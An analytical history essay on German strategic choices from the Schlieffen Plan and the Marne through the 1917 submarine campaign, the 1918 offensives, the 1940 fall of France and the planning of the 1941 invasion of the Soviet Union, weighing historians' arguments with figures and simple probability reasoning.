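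Kuhl and Groener had reasons to blame someone else for the failure. Kuhl had accepted Hentsch's order on First Army's behalf. Groener was among those who had helped Moltke decide to spare the Netherlands, as Petersen notes, and he later became one of Moltke's harshest critics. Moltke had died in 1916 and could not reply.

Hentsch, who was also dead, was the other convenient man to blame. An army inquiry had cleared him in 1917, but for many German officers the "miracle of the Marne" was his order to retreat, according to Magistoria's *El labrador y la serpiente* (2020). The official history is usually sober, but its roughly fifty pages on his mission are not objective. He could hardly have caused the defeat alone, since Bülow had decided to withdraw before Hentsch reached Kluck. If First Army had stayed, it would have faced the French Sixth Army with the British behind its left flank.

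Some officers defended Moltke. Georg Wetzell, who had headed the operations section during the war, argued that Moltke had improved the plan. Moltke's defenders struggled to be heard, Ehlert and colleagues write, because the state archive that produced the official history restricted access to the files. In 1934 the archive refused to publish a later memorandum in which Schlieffen again proposed to march through the Netherlands, because it feared damaging Germany's position in the argument over who had caused the war. Ordinary readers could not see how far Schlieffen himself had doubted that his army was strong enough until the historian Gerhard Ritter published the 1905 text in 1956.

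### Was there a Schlieffen Plan?

In 1999 Terence Zuber, a historian and former US Army officer, went much further, arguing that there had never been a Schlieffen Plan and that officers had invented it in the 1920s to excuse their own failure. The memorandum dealt only with a war on one front and used 24 "ghost divisions" that the army did not have, so Zuber concluded that Schlieffen wrote it to argue for a much bigger army. He also pointed out that Schlieffen's daughters had kept the memorandum among the family papers, and that Schlieffen's staff exercises rehearsed counter-attacks near the border. He believed Germany's real plans were defensive.

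His best point is about the missing divisions, but Holmes answers it. Prussia had put barely trained replacement troops into the field in 1866 and 1870, and in 1905 many army districts had spare battalions and batteries around which to build new units. Robert Foley adds, in the volume by Ehlert and colleagues, that the war ministry raised four new corps within six weeks in the First World War. So Schlieffen was counting on troops that Germany could probably have found. They would not have been good troops, but he could have used them to free better units for harder tasks.

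Foley also doubts that the exercises reveal the war plan. Schlieffen used them mainly to train officers, and he often intervened to try out an idea. He also sent the reports to every corps in the army, which he is unlikely to have done if they contained his most secret intentions. A surviving summary of the deployment orders for 1905–06 is better evidence. In one of that year's two plans, Schlieffen placed the whole army, 26 corps and 20 reserve divisions, north of Metz, ready to advance through Belgium and the Netherlands. Those orders came before the memorandum could have taken effect.

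Mombauer relies on what people wrote at the time. In December 1912 Moltke told the chancellor that Germany would have to violate Belgian neutrality to attack France. After the Marne, the Bavarian representative at headquarters complained in his diary that Moltke and his staff "could only turn the handle and run Schlieffen's film". He wrote this in 1914 or 1915, so the plan cannot have been invented in the 1920s. Gross, who found further papers, reports that Schlieffen's last staff exercise covered encircling Paris from both west and east. But he agrees with Zuber that the memorandum was not a finished plan of operations, and reads it as guidance for Schlieffen's successor.

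Holmes has since moved closer to Zuber on another point, finding no evidence that Schlieffen ever meant to make the great sweep through Belgium in a war against both France and Russia. In his last exercise, in December 1905, Schlieffen planned for such a war by waiting for both enemies to attack and then striking back. If Holmes is right, Moltke's mistake was to attempt the sweep at all in a two-front war, and the Schlieffen school blamed him for the wrong thing.

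### Whether a victory would have ended the war

Herwig thinks small changes could have reversed the outcome of the battle and altered much of the century's history. One of the corps sent east might have filled the gap. Kluck and Bülow might have ignored Hentsch. The French government might have dismissed Joffre in late August, after his own plan had collapsed, or French morale might have broken, as the Germans expected. Kluck later said he had failed chiefly because the French infantry were so resilient. He said the Germans had "never counted" on men being able to retreat for ten days, sleep on the ground and then attack.

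The German failure was only partly due to chance. The Germans had seen the French fight on after terrible defeats in 1870, so they could have planned for the same in 1914. Moltke also chose to send the two corps away because he mistakenly believed he had already won. It was bad luck for the Germans that Joffre kept his command, and they could not have influenced that. But they had also been lucky, because Joffre had begun the war by attacking in Lorraine and the Ardennes while their strongest armies marched around his left flank.

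Winning the battle might not have won the war. Most German military writers were certain that the war would have ended if Kluck had crushed the French Sixth Army. Gerhard Tappen, Moltke's chief of operations and usually an optimist, doubted it. He expected the British to fight on even if Paris fell. Kluck would then have had to turn and face them, and Tappen thought both sides would probably have ended up exhausted.

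France's record supports him. By the end of 1914 it had lost the territory that produced 64 per cent of its iron and half its coal, and it went on fighting for four more years. In 1870, after the emperor had surrendered with an army at Sedan, a new government raised fresh forces and held out for almost five months. France lost that war, but it fought without the allies it had in 1914, Russia and Britain. Losing Paris would still have hurt France more than losing the northern mines, because many of the railways Joffre depended on met there.

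Contingency therefore explains where and when the advance stopped better than it explains why the war was long. To win quickly, the Germans had to destroy the French army, which at the Marne would have meant pursuing it with failing horses, far ahead of their supply trains. If the French had escaped southwards, Germany would have faced the endless war Schlieffen had feared, with Russia still undefeated in the east.

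## The German offensives of 1918: breakthroughs without a strategic aim

The defeat at the Marne left Germany in a long war. By the end of 1916 a British naval blockade was keeping out food and raw materials, and the Allies had more men and more factories. Germany's leaders tried to end the war with submarines in 1917, which brought the United States into it. The Americans needed about a year to raise an army and ship it to France, so the German command had one more chance to win on land before that army arrived.

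### The submarine decision of January 1917

Under the laws of war at sea, a warship had to stop an unarmed merchant ship, search it and see the crew to safety before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to do this risked ramming and gunfire, and the British increased the danger by hiding guns on ships that looked harmless. Unrestricted submarine warfare meant sinking any ship near Britain without warning, including neutral ones. Germany had begun such attacks in 1915 and had backed down more than once after Americans died.

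Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff, chief of the admiralty staff, argued for resuming unrestricted submarine warfare in a memorandum to Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg, by then chief of the General Staff, *Unrestricted Submarine Warfare (December 22, 1916)*. Holtzendorff reckoned that about 10¾ million tons of shipping supplied Britain, including some 3 million tons of neutral ships. He expected submarines to sink 600,000 tons a month, or 3 million in five months, and fear to keep away at least two-fifths of the neutral ships, another 1.2 million tons. Britain would thus lose 4.2 million tons, or 39 per cent. The North American harvest had also been poor, so Britain would need more ships to bring grain from as far away as Australia. Holtzendorff concluded that Britain would sue for peace within five months. He called this Germany's last such opportunity and said the submarines had to start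 by 1 February to use it before the next harvest.

He took war with the United States seriously but thought it would come too late to matter. He argued that ships were too scarce for the Americans to bring over many soldiers.

The military leaders met on 8 January 1917 and agreed that if the chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, refused to accept unrestricted submarine warfare, they would have him replaced. He did not object when they met at Pless the next day. *Choosing Unrestricted Submarine Warfare, 1916-1917* (Gay, 2026) reprints the report of a 1920 German parliamentary inquiry, which found that everyone present clearly expected war with the United States. The inquiry also found that the German government had itself encouraged President Wilson to propose peace talks, and that nobody at Pless discussed his efforts.

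### Why Britain held out

The submarines sank as much shipping as Holtzendorff had promised, an average of 629,862 tons a month for the first four months, according to Herwig's *Total Rhetoric, Limited War*. His forecast did not look absurd even to the British. In April Admiral Jellicoe, the head of the Royal Navy, told an American colleague that Germany would win unless the losses stopped, and that he could see no way of stopping them.

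Holtzendorff was wrong to expect that sinking ships would force Britain to surrender. He had assumed that the British could not change how they farmed, ate and shipped goods. But they ploughed up grassland, introduced mild rationing, and saved about thirteen weeks' worth of wheat flour by mixing other flours into their bread. They also gave grain priority over other cargoes, and four ships a day could carry all the grain they needed. Holtzendorff had dismissed convoys, groups of merchant ships under naval escort, as easy targets. The Allies adopted them in the summer of 1917 and, by Herwig's figures, lost only 393 of the 95,000 ships that crossed the Atlantic in convoy.

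Herwig also stresses that Germany had too few submarines. A naval study of 1914 had called for at least 222. Germany had 111 when the campaign began, and repairs and travelling time left about 32 on patrol around Britain. More boats would have sunk more ships, but the shortage can't explain why the forecast failed, since the boats Germany had did meet the monthly target.

The United States declared war on 6 April 1917. The tsar had fallen in March, about two months after the meeting at Pless, and Germany would soon be rid of its eastern enemy. Gay points out that German leaders could not have foreseen this. They could, however, have checked their assumptions about American troops more carefully. Holtzendorff had expected the crews of German ships lying in American ports to disable most of them, but eighteen large ones carried almost half of the 962,000 soldiers whom the US Navy escorted to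 France.

### The choice to attack

Russia's collapse allowed Germany to move 48 divisions west. Watson (2016), in *German Spring Offensives 1918*, counts 191 German divisions on the Western Front by the spring, against 178 Allied ones. Erich Ludendorff, Hindenburg's deputy, ran the army in practice and had great influence over the government. He wanted to use this advantage before the Americans arrived in strength.

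According to Perlego's *Ludendorff Offensive*, Ludendorff still expected in September 1917 to stay on the defensive the following spring. Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria and the Kaiser's son Wilhelm, who commanded the two army groups that would do most of the attacking, doubted the plan to attack, as did their staffs. The alternative was a compromise peace, but the introduction to GHDI's *The Third Supreme Army Command and German War Aims* (1918) argues that Germany's ruling classes stood to lose power and privilege by compromising and to keep them by winning. Ludendorff also believed in attacking as a general principle. In a letter of February 1918, which Gross quotes, he wrote that "attack has always been the Germans' way of fighting".

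Wilhelm's chief of staff, Schulenburg, proposed attacking the French at Verdun, because he thought a military disaster would break France but probably not Britain. Ludendorff chose to attack the British, whose army he considered less skilled. Flanders, close to the Channel ports, was the obvious place to hurt them, but the ground there was usually too wet until mid-April. Hindenburg, in *Paul von Hindenburg on the Opening of the Lys Offensive*, recalls that with the Americans coming "we could not wait until then". The Germans therefore made their first attack farther south, between Arras and La Fère.

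### The methods of March 1918

Earlier in the war, attackers had shelled a position for days to destroy it, so the defenders also knew where to send their reserves. The Germans had developed a different method on the eastern front.

1. They moved guns and men up in secret.
2. On 21 March, at 4.20 in the morning, 6,473 guns and 3,532 mortars opened fire and kept it up for five hours. Colonel Georg Bruchmüller, who planned the bombardment, wanted only to stun the defenders long enough for the infantry to reach them.
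3. Assault troops then advanced in small groups that covered one another. They went round strongpoints and pushed as far as they could into the enemy's rear.
4. Other units followed to deal with the strongpoints.
5. Commanders sent reserves to the places where the attack was succeeding and gave up on those where it had stalled.

Historians call this infiltration. It needed good soldiers, so the army gave its assault divisions the fittest men, the best equipment and horses, and four weeks of special training.

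On the first day the Germans took 255 square kilometres, a very large gain by the standards of trench warfare. Fog helped them, and so did the weakness of the British Fifth Army, which took the worst of the attack. Paier's *The German Offensives, 1918. An Analysis of Operations and Leadership (part II)* puts the Fifth Army at twelve infantry divisions for 42 kilometres of front, with half-finished defences, and the neighbouring Third Army at fourteen for 28 kilometres. The Third Army faced the same methods and gave up much less ground. The breakthrough is therefore some evidence of German skill, but weaker evidence than if the whole British line had given way.

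### The five offensives

| Offensive | Began | Opponent | Ground gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael | 21 March | British | about 3,100 square kilometres, up to 40 miles deep |
| Georgette | 9 April | British and Portuguese, in Flanders | nearly all that the British had won at Passchendaele in 1917 |
| Blücher | 27 May | French and British, north-east of Paris | a bulge 20 miles deep and 30 wide, reaching the Marne |
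| Gneisenau | 9 June | French | little |
| Marneschutz-Reims | 15 July | French and Americans | a foothold across the Marne, soon abandoned |

Michael stopped on 5 April. In an article on HistoryNet, the military historian David Zabecki, a retired American general, gives the casualties as 239,000 German and 254,740 Allied. Within days Ludendorff launched Georgette, an older plan that he had reduced because he had too few troops left for the original. It caused 86,000 German, 82,040 British and 30,000 French casualties. Some of the defenders had already faced the new German methods in March. They left their forward posts empty and booby-trapped, and fell back when outflanked instead of waiting to be cut off.

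Ludendorff still meant to finish the British in Flanders, with an attack called Hagen. French reserves had moved north to help there, so he first attacked towards Paris to draw them away. This diversion, Blücher, went so well that he turned it into a major offensive and used five of the divisions he was saving for Hagen. Ferdinand Foch, the new Allied commander-in-chief, left the French reserves where they were. The advance lengthened the German front in this sector from 37 to 62 miles, and the Germans could not use the one railway into the new territory because the French held both ends of it, at Reims and Compiègne. A further attack, Gneisenau, achieved nothing of importance. Another, Marneschutz-Reims, was meant to capture Reims and its railway but had failed by the evening of the first day.

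On 18 July Ludendorff was at Rupprecht's headquarters, going over the plans for Hagen. He opened the meeting by dismissing rumours of large French reserves in the forest of Villers-Cotterêts, since he had concluded from his casualty estimates that the French could have none. Almost as soon as he had finished, reports came in that the French were attacking from that direction. Some of the German heavy artillery was already on its way north. Ludendorff cancelled Hagen two days later.

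### The remark about punching a hole

When Rupprecht's headquarters asked about the aim of Operation Michael, Ludendorff is supposed to have replied that the army would punch a hole and see what followed, as it had done in Russia. Historians take the remark from Rupprecht's war diary, published in 1929, so it is second-hand, and Rupprecht had doubted the offensive from the start.

The orders partly support his view. The order of 10 March, which Hindenburg quotes in *Paul von Hindenburg on the Opening of the German Spring Offensive*, gave Rupprecht's army group the "first great tactical objective" of cutting off the British in a bulge near Cambrai and reaching a line through Bapaume and Péronne. Ludendorff then intended to turn north and roll up the British front, but Watson notes that he refused to name any final place to capture. His planners were equally vague about how a victory would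 lead to peace. Zabecki found that for Hagen they described the longer-term results in loose political and psychological terms.

### Amiens and Hazebrouck

In *Operational Art and the German 1918 Offensives*, Zabecki (2009) does not dispute the German decision to attack the British first, but argues that the Germans should have aimed at the British supply system. It was fragile, and its railways depended on two junctions, Amiens in the south and Hazebrouck in Flanders. Without them, the British would have struggled to supply their front or move reserves along it. The Germans came close to both towns but, in Zabecki's view, never fully understood their importance.

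Georgette was supposed to take the rail junction at Hazebrouck, but Ludendorff spread his attacks too widely. In Michael he sent most of his reinforcements to the southernmost army, the Eighteenth, because it was advancing fastest. Paier counts seventeen of the twenty-five reinforcing divisions going there, which contradicts the British military writer Basil Liddell Hart's charge that Ludendorff fed the stalled attack farther north. Sending reserves wherever the enemy gives way works for a battalion in a trench system, but applied to whole armies it drew the Germans away from the objectives that mattered, because the British were weakest where they had least to lose. Zabecki calls the German idea of operations "tactics on a grand scale". By July the staff was considering Amiens again, as part of a plan that needed fifty divisions, but Rupprecht wrote in his diary that the plan existed "only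 on paper".

### Whether any target could have won

Watson agrees that missing the junctions was Ludendorff's worst mistake, but doubts whether the army had the men, materials and transport to defeat Britain and France at all. Paier has similar doubts about the March offensive. The route west crossed the old Somme battlefield, where years of shelling had left almost no usable roads, and supplies could not keep up. On 28 March the advance stopped near Albert, though airmen had seen no enemy between there and Amiens. Rudolf Binding, a staff officer, drove forward to find out why and met soldiers leading cows, carrying wine and looted notepaper, and wearing top hats. After three years of blockade they had reached British stores and French cellars, and many were drunk.

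Paier thinks a few more divisions on this route would have changed little, and that an advance passing south of Amiens might have had a better chance. If the British had then left the continent, about 100 French divisions would have faced some 200 German ones before the Americans arrived in strength. That is the best case for Zabecki's argument, and it depends on everything going right within a few weeks. Even Zabecki thinks Hagen could not have worked in July, so the disagreement is about March and April. Taking Amiens then would have hurt the British badly, but it is less clear that they would have asked for peace. They could still have supplied their troops by sea, or taken them home and kept up the blockade.

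The losses were also harder for Germany to bear. The Germans lost 325,000 men in Michael and Georgette together, and the Allies about 367,000. But by the summer 10,000 Americans were landing in France each day, enough to replace the Allied losses from both battles in about five weeks, while Germany had no such reserve. Paier, in *The German Offensives, 1918. An Analysis of Operations and Leadership (part I)*, puts German casualties for all five offensives at about half a million. Watson's figure is nearly a million, perhaps because he counts more of the sick and lightly wounded.

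A disproportionate share of the dead came from the assault divisions, which had the army's best men and attacked first. The survivors and the weaker divisions had to hold a front 120 kilometres longer than in March, much of it in bulges that the Allies could attack from the sides. The army had advanced well past its culminating point. By 6 August the Allies had pushed the Germans back to where Operation Blücher had started. Two days later the British and French attacked near Amiens with 456 tanks and no preliminary bombardment, and some German units surrendered almost without a fight. At the end of September the generals told the Kaiser that the war was lost.

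## The defeat of France in 1940: skill, risk and luck

In the spring of 1918 the German army broke through the Allied line but lacked the men and transport to go on. In May 1940 it broke through again, at Sedan on the river Meuse, and a week later its tanks reached the Channel. France signed an armistice on 22 June, six weeks after the invasion began. The German army owes much of its reputation to this campaign, although most of its generals had thought the plan far too risky.

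### From Belgium to the Ardennes

Hitler wanted to attack in the west as soon as Poland had fallen. On 19 October 1939 Franz Halder, the chief of the General Staff, presented a plan for a frontal push through central Belgium. It would force the Allies back to the river Somme but exhaust the German army, so the main attack on France could not begin until 1942. Hitler disliked the plan. Rees and Wawro, in *Success of the German Army*, mention a theory that the generals had made it unattractive on purpose, to discourage him from widening the war. Hitler, too, seems to have expected a slow campaign. In December, as Rees and Tooze note, he ordered the arms industry to triple ammunition output within six months because he remembered the shell shortage of 1914, but he gave tanks no such priority.

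Erich von Manstein, chief of staff of the army group facing Luxembourg and southern Belgium, expected the Allies to march into Belgium to meet the Germans. He wanted to put the main attack south of them, through the wooded hills of the Ardennes and over the Meuse at Sedan. Heinz Guderian, a tank general who was staying nearby, persuaded him that the armoured divisions should then drive straight for the Channel without waiting for the infantry. Manstein sent the high command seven memoranda between October and January, but it rejected them all and passed none to Hitler.

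On 10 January 1940 a German aircraft came down near Mechelen-aan-de-Maas in Belgium with an officer carrying plans for the attack through Belgium. Many accounts treat this accident as the reason for the change of plan, and Tooze agrees with Rees that without it Hitler might have gone ahead with the old one. The dates leave room for doubt, because the revision of 30 January changed only details and the main attack did not move to the Ardennes until 24 February. By then Manstein's staff had bypassed the high command. Halder had got rid of Manstein by giving him a corps far from the front, but two of Manstein's officers told Hitler's adjutant about his ideas. Hitler, who had already suggested an attack at Sedan, heard Manstein in person on 17 February and adopted his plan.

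Halder now changed his mind and defended the plan against fierce protests from other generals. He argued that Germany was in such a hopeless position that it should take even the slightest chance of a decisive victory. This resembles the reasoning of a declining state. But his version of the plan left out Guderian's dash to the sea and had the tanks wait at the Meuse until the infantry caught up.

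### The two armies compared

Frieser (2013) argues in *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, the official German history of the campaign, that both armies were sound and that the Allied leaders had good reason to be confident. The ground force figures below are his, and the aircraft figures come from other historians.

| | Germany | Allies |
|---|---|---|
| Divisions | 135 | 151 |
| Tanks | 2,439 | 3,254 (French only) |
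| Guns | 7,378 | about 14,000 |
| Single-engined German and all Allied fighters | 836 | 1,106 |
| All combat aircraft | about 3,500 | about 2,600 (French and British) |

The Germans led the Allies only in the total number of aircraft, because they committed nearly their whole air force while the Allies held part of theirs back for a long war. Only a tenth of the German army was motorised. It had 120,000 vehicles to the French army's 300,000, and half of its soldiers had only a few weeks' training. French tanks had thicker armour and better guns than German ones.

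German tanks had radios, and the newer models carried a crew of five, whereas a French tank commander had to load the gun himself. The Germans also put their tanks into ten armoured divisions, while the French scattered many of theirs among the infantry. Germany sent seven of its armoured divisions through the Ardennes, and as a result about 60,000 Germans attacked some 20,000 French troops at Sedan.

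### Where the attack could have failed

The armoured group under Ewald von Kleist had to move 41,000 vehicles through the Ardennes on four roads. By 13 May one of its columns stretched about 250 kilometres, from the Meuse to the Rhine. French airmen had reported armoured convoys on the first night and tanks with bridging equipment soon after, but their commanders thought this was a secondary attack. The Allies sent their bombers to Belgium instead, where a British force of 135 bombers was down to 72 by 12 May. In *The Wages of Destruction*, Tooze argues that air attacks on the stalled columns could have reduced the advance to chaos.

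The Germans tried to cross the Meuse at Sedan on 13 May. They were short of artillery ammunition, with 12 rounds per gun a day to the French 30, and relied on eight hours of bombing instead. The bombing did little damage to the bunkers, but French gunners fled from it. Two of the three armoured divisions failed in their early attempts to cross, and much of the success came from six platoons, mostly assault engineers. That evening, French infantry abandoned the last prepared position, on the Bulson ridge, because of a rumour that German tanks were behind them, although no German tank had yet crossed the river. The next day the Allies sent every available light bomber against the bridges and lost nearly half of them without destroying a bridge.

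Guderian had orders to stop within eight kilometres of the river. He threatened to resign, got permission for a "reconnaissance in force", and on 14 May turned two of his three armoured divisions west. He sent the third south to the heights at Stonne, where a French armoured division was preparing to attack the crossing. The village changed hands seventeen times. Manstein's plan had included a southward attack to protect the flank, but Halder had removed it. Farther north, Erwin Rommel, commanding another armoured division, switched off his radios so that nobody could recall him.

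The tanks now had an open flank some 300 kilometres long, with almost no infantry behind them. Halder wrote in his diary on 17 May that Hitler was "terribly nervous" about it. Hitler ordered a halt, which the commanders at the front largely evaded. He had some reason to worry, because Charles de Gaulle's new armoured division attacked from the south on the 17th and again on the 19th, when it came within a mile of Guderian's headquarters. De Gaulle asked for two infantry divisions to support him, but his superiors refused. On 20 May the Germans reached the sea near Abbeville, cutting off the Allied armies in Belgium.

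On 24 May Hitler halted the tanks outside Dunkirk, the last port from which those armies could escape. By 4 June ships had evacuated 338,000 men. HistoryNet's *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, a review of Frieser's book, calls the order inane but objects to his contrast between clever generals and a stupid Hitler, since the generals also made plenty of mistakes. Britain kept much of its trained army and did not make peace, which left Germany with no way to end the war even though it had won the campaign.

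### Why the French reacted slowly

The French had received warnings of the attack. In March 1940 Swiss intelligence found six or seven armoured divisions near the Luxembourg border, and on 30 April the French military attaché in Bern predicted an attack at Sedan between 8 and 10 May. But there had been false alarms in January and April, and the warnings did not fit what Maurice Gamelin, the French commander-in-chief, expected. After a 1938 war game that tested an armoured attack through the Ardennes, the French army concluded that the forest and the river would delay the Germans long enough for reserves to arrive. As late as 13 May, French intelligence expected the main attack in central Belgium. Robert Doughty, an American historian of the battle, thinks its analysts noted reports that matched their view of German intentions and paid too little attention to what the Germans could do.

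French doctrine also led commanders to underestimate how quickly the Germans could attack. The French would not have crossed a defended river without first bringing up a mass of artillery, so they assumed the Germans would spend days doing the same. To protect secrecy, Gamelin preferred telephones and couriers to radio. According to HistoryNet, German units usually acted on an order within minutes, while the French took two or three days. The Germans had at least twelve times as many trained radio operators. Gamelin's successor, Maxime Weygand, later set up headquarters in a castle with a single telephone, which was unattended from noon to two while the operator had lunch.

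Gamelin had few troops left to send in any case. Over the winter he had moved the Seventh Army, with some of his best and most mobile divisions, out of the general reserve to the Channel end of his line. When the Germans invaded on 10 May, the Seventh Army set off for Breda in the Netherlands, far from Sedan. On 16 May Winston Churchill, the new British prime minister, asked where the strategic reserve was, and Gamelin replied that there was none. Joffre had also sent his troops to the wrong place in 1914, but he could move them back by train while the Germans walked. In 1940 the tanks covered the ground in days, and German aircraft forced French troop trains to run only at night.

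### Skill or luck

Frieser sees the campaign as a desperate gamble that succeeded because the Germans coped better with friction and the fog of war. He finds no evidence that the army had planned a Blitzkrieg, or "lightning war". Its staff officers expected a war like that of 1914–1918, and Guderian's unauthorised advance produced the speed that later made the word famous. Wawro calls the victory "almost accidental". Ernest May's book on the campaign also attacks the idea that the result was inevitable, according to a review, America's *Strange Victory*. Tooze gives the German troops great credit for marching and fighting for days almost without sleep, but thinks historians have struggled to accept how easily events could have gone differently. The Germans had committed all their armour, and he argues that a failed attack would have left them with nothing to stop an Allied counter-offensive.

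An essay in Quarterly Review replies that armies make their own luck. It admires Hitler's judgement far too much, but its argument deserves an answer. Guderian had insisted on radios for tanks years earlier. German officers trained in mission command, under which a superior sets the aim and leaves the method to the officer on the spot, so disobedience like Guderian's was predictable, even if nobody could predict where it would occur. The essay also argues that a long run of accidents would not all have favoured one side. The New York Journal of Books review of *Blitzkrieg*, Lloyd Clark's history of the campaign, argues more moderately that the French could have stopped the advance on several occasions if they had massed their tanks, but that the German generals had more freedom to make decisions and made them faster.

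The argument about accidents is weaker because many of them followed from one French decision, to send the best troops north. Gamelin settled on the advance to Breda on 12 March, more than two weeks after the Germans had fixed their plan. Manstein deserves credit for foreseeing an Allied advance into Belgium, but he could not have known that it would include the French reserve.

The fighting in Belgium gives some idea of how well the Germans fought without surprise. At Hannut on 12 and 13 May, two German armoured divisions met two French mechanised ones that were expecting them. The French knocked out about 160 tanks and lost 105, though the Germans held the field afterwards and repaired most of theirs. The French delayed the Germans long enough for the infantry behind to dig in at Gembloux, where a Moroccan division then drove off a direct attack. These Germans had the same radios and doctrine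 as Guderian's men. They faced much better troops than he did, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that choosing the weak point at Sedan mattered at least as much as fighting well there. German daring could also fail, as it did on the first day around The Hague, where paratroopers landed but the Dutch retook the airfields by evening.

### What one victory can prove

Suppose an observer in June 1940 is considering two theories. According to one, the German army is so much stronger than its opponents that it would win a campaign like this 80 per cent of the time. According to the other, it is an ordinary army that took a gamble with a 30 per cent chance of success. Before the campaign he thinks the theories equally likely. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that the army is much stronger, now that it has won:

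(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 0.73

The victory should raise his confidence from 50 to about 73 per cent. His estimate of the army's chance of winning another equally difficult campaign rises from 55 to 66 per cent, which still leaves a one in three chance of defeat. These figures depend on his starting estimates. Further victories would give him more evidence, provided that each was an independent test.

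| Belief that the army is much stronger | After one victory | After three victories |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 83% |
| 50% | 73% | 95% |
| 80% | 91% | 99% |

Poland hardly counts as one of the three. If a much stronger army would have beaten Poland 95 per cent of the time and an ordinary one 90 per cent, the victory raises the probability that the German army was much stronger only from 50 to 51 per cent.

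The argument about luck is largely about whether an ordinary army would have had a 30 per cent chance of winning. Someone who thinks it would have had one chance in twenty should end up 94 per cent sure that the Germans were much stronger. The details of the campaign can also reduce confidence in German superiority. Suppose a much stronger army would usually win comfortably, and would win after a string of narrow escapes only 20 per cent of the time, while an ordinary army would win that way 25 per cent of the time. An observer who knows about the narrow escapes should then lower his confidence that the Germans were much stronger from 50 to 44 per cent.

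### The lesson German leaders drew

Nazi propaganda credited the victory to Hitler's genius, and the armed forces' high command credited the "revolutionary dynamic" of the regime. Foreign journalists preferred to credit a new kind of war fought with tanks and aircraft. In Tooze's view, this explanation suited the Allies because it drew attention away from their own commanders' incompetence. HistoryNet describes Blitzkrieg as an explanation invented afterwards, which in time misled even the Germans about what had happened. The reviewer adds that a fast, daring campaign that confused and destroyed its enemy still sounds to him like Blitzkrieg. He has a point about the word, but that does not mean the Germans had a method they could repeat.

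Halder knew how much of the campaign had been improvised. Quarterly Review reports that on 28 June he remarked that war is always a system of ad hoc measures. A year later the German army tried to repeat its success by invading the Soviet Union. Frieser and Doughty regard that invasion as the first campaign the army planned as a Blitzkrieg.

Tooze lists conditions that helped the Germans in France but had little to do with their skill. The Channel lay only a few hundred kilometres from the German border, and the region had a dense network of good roads, so lorries could supply the tanks from the railheads. The troops could live off some of the richest farmland in Europe. The sea blocked the Allied armies' retreat, so the Germans could trap them without surrounding them on every side.

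## The invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941: a misjudged opponent

After defeating France, the German army believed, as Gross writes, that it had a recipe for operational victory. It applied this recipe when it invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, with about 3 million men on a front 900 miles wide. The generals planned to destroy the Soviet Red Army near the border and expected the state to collapse soon afterwards. By mid-October their troops had taken more than 1.5 million prisoners in three great encirclements, but the state had not collapsed and the Red Army was larger than they had planned for.

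### The plan and the warnings

Hitler asked the army to study an invasion on 21 July 1940, a month after the French armistice. The US Department of the Army's *The German Campaign in Russia* (1955) describes what followed, drawing partly on accounts Halder wrote for the Americans after the war. Hitler said at the end of July that the campaign made sense only if it smashed the Soviet Union in one blow. He thought war between Nazism and communism was inevitable, so he preferred to fight it soon. Moltke had reasoned the same way about Russia in 1912. Admiral Erich Raeder, the head of the navy, disagreed. He told Hitler in November that the Soviets needed German help to build their fleet and would not attack for years, so Germany should beat Britain first.

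Major General Erich Marcks delivered the first full plan for the invasion on 5 August 1940. He wanted the main force to pass north of the Pripyat Marshes, which divided the border region, and go straight to Moscow. He argued that the Russians could not retreat as they had before Napoleon in 1812, because a modern army cannot abandon the factories that supply it. He expected 147 German divisions to reach a line from Rostov to Archangel in nine to seventeen weeks. The range was wide mainly because the Germans would have to stop for three to six weeks to bring up supplies if the Red Army was still fighting when they neared Moscow. Marcks also conceded that the Soviet government might withdraw into Asia and stay at war indefinitely.

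Ernst Köstring, the German military attaché in Moscow, read the plan and told Marcks that taking the city would not decide the war. The Soviets had a great deal of industry beyond the Urals, and he thought they could improvise well enough to reorganise their railways without Moscow.

Friedrich Paulus, Halder's deputy, tested a later version of the invasion plan in a three-part staff war game on 29 November and 3 and 7 December 1940. European Russia widens like a funnel towards the east, so an invader's front grows longer as he advances. In the last part of the game, the players found that the German army would hardly be strong enough to cover that front if the Red Army could keep resisting. Paulus reported this to Halder. A week later, the chiefs of staff of the armies and army groups met and concluded that they would defeat the Soviet Union within eight to ten weeks.

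Georg Thomas, who ran the armed forces' economic office, studied what Germany would gain from the invasion and calculated that European Russia without the Urals held 75 per cent of Soviet arms capacity. But he warned that in a long war Germany would profit only if it solved the transport problem and persuaded civilians to stay and cooperate, and that it would need oil from the Caucasus to make any use of the land it had taken. Hitler acknowledged the value of the study but made no basic change to his plans. In the spring of 1941 a few air force experts visited six Soviet aircraft factories in the Urals and reported that a large production programme was under way, but their report had no effect either.

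Most of these warnings described what would go wrong if the Red Army survived the first battles, and the men in charge were sure that it would not. Paulus's game could not test that belief, because the players had to assume it was true or false before they could play the last part.

### How far the lorries could go

Eduard Wagner, the army's quartermaster general, had to supply the invasion over distances several times greater than those in France. According to the website Weapons and Warfare, the plan was to advance about 300 miles and then pause while railway troops repaired the lines and built up depots for the final attack.

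Davie (2017), in *The Influence of Railways on Military Operations in the Russo-German War 1941–1945*, gives figures that show why a pause was necessary. The army's long-distance lorries could carry 60,000 tonnes at once and do about 9 million tonne-kilometres of work a day (one tonne-kilometre is a tonne moved one kilometre). The invading divisions needed 32,000 tonnes a day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the greatest distance at which the lorries could meet the whole need:

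9,000,000 ÷ 32,000 ≈ 280 km

Beyond that distance each lorry spends longer on the road and delivers less. Breakdowns reduce deliveries further, and in the first month alone the army lost the use of 25 to 30 per cent of its transport vehicles.

| Distance from the depot | Share of daily need delivered, all lorries running | With 30 per cent out of action |
|---|---|---|
| 280 km | 100% | 70% |
| 400 km (roughly Smolensk to Moscow) | 70% | 49% |
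| 1,070 km (the Polish border to Moscow) | 26% | 18% |

The Germans therefore had to move their depots forward by rail, first to Minsk and then beyond. Soviet tracks were wider than German ones, so railway troops had to shift the rails before German trains could use them. Wagner's planners wanted 24 trains a day for each of the three army groups (North, Centre and South), just enough to deliver the 32,000 tonnes. That included fuel, ammunition and some food, but no replacement men, horses or equipment. Later in the war an army group needed 75 trains on an ordinary day.

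### What German intelligence believed

| | German estimate | Actual figure |
|---|---|---|
| Men in the Red Army, June 1941 | 2 million | over 5 million |
| Divisions | about 200 | 401 by 1 August, after losing 46 |
| Tanks | about 10,000 | over 20,000, many of them out of repair |
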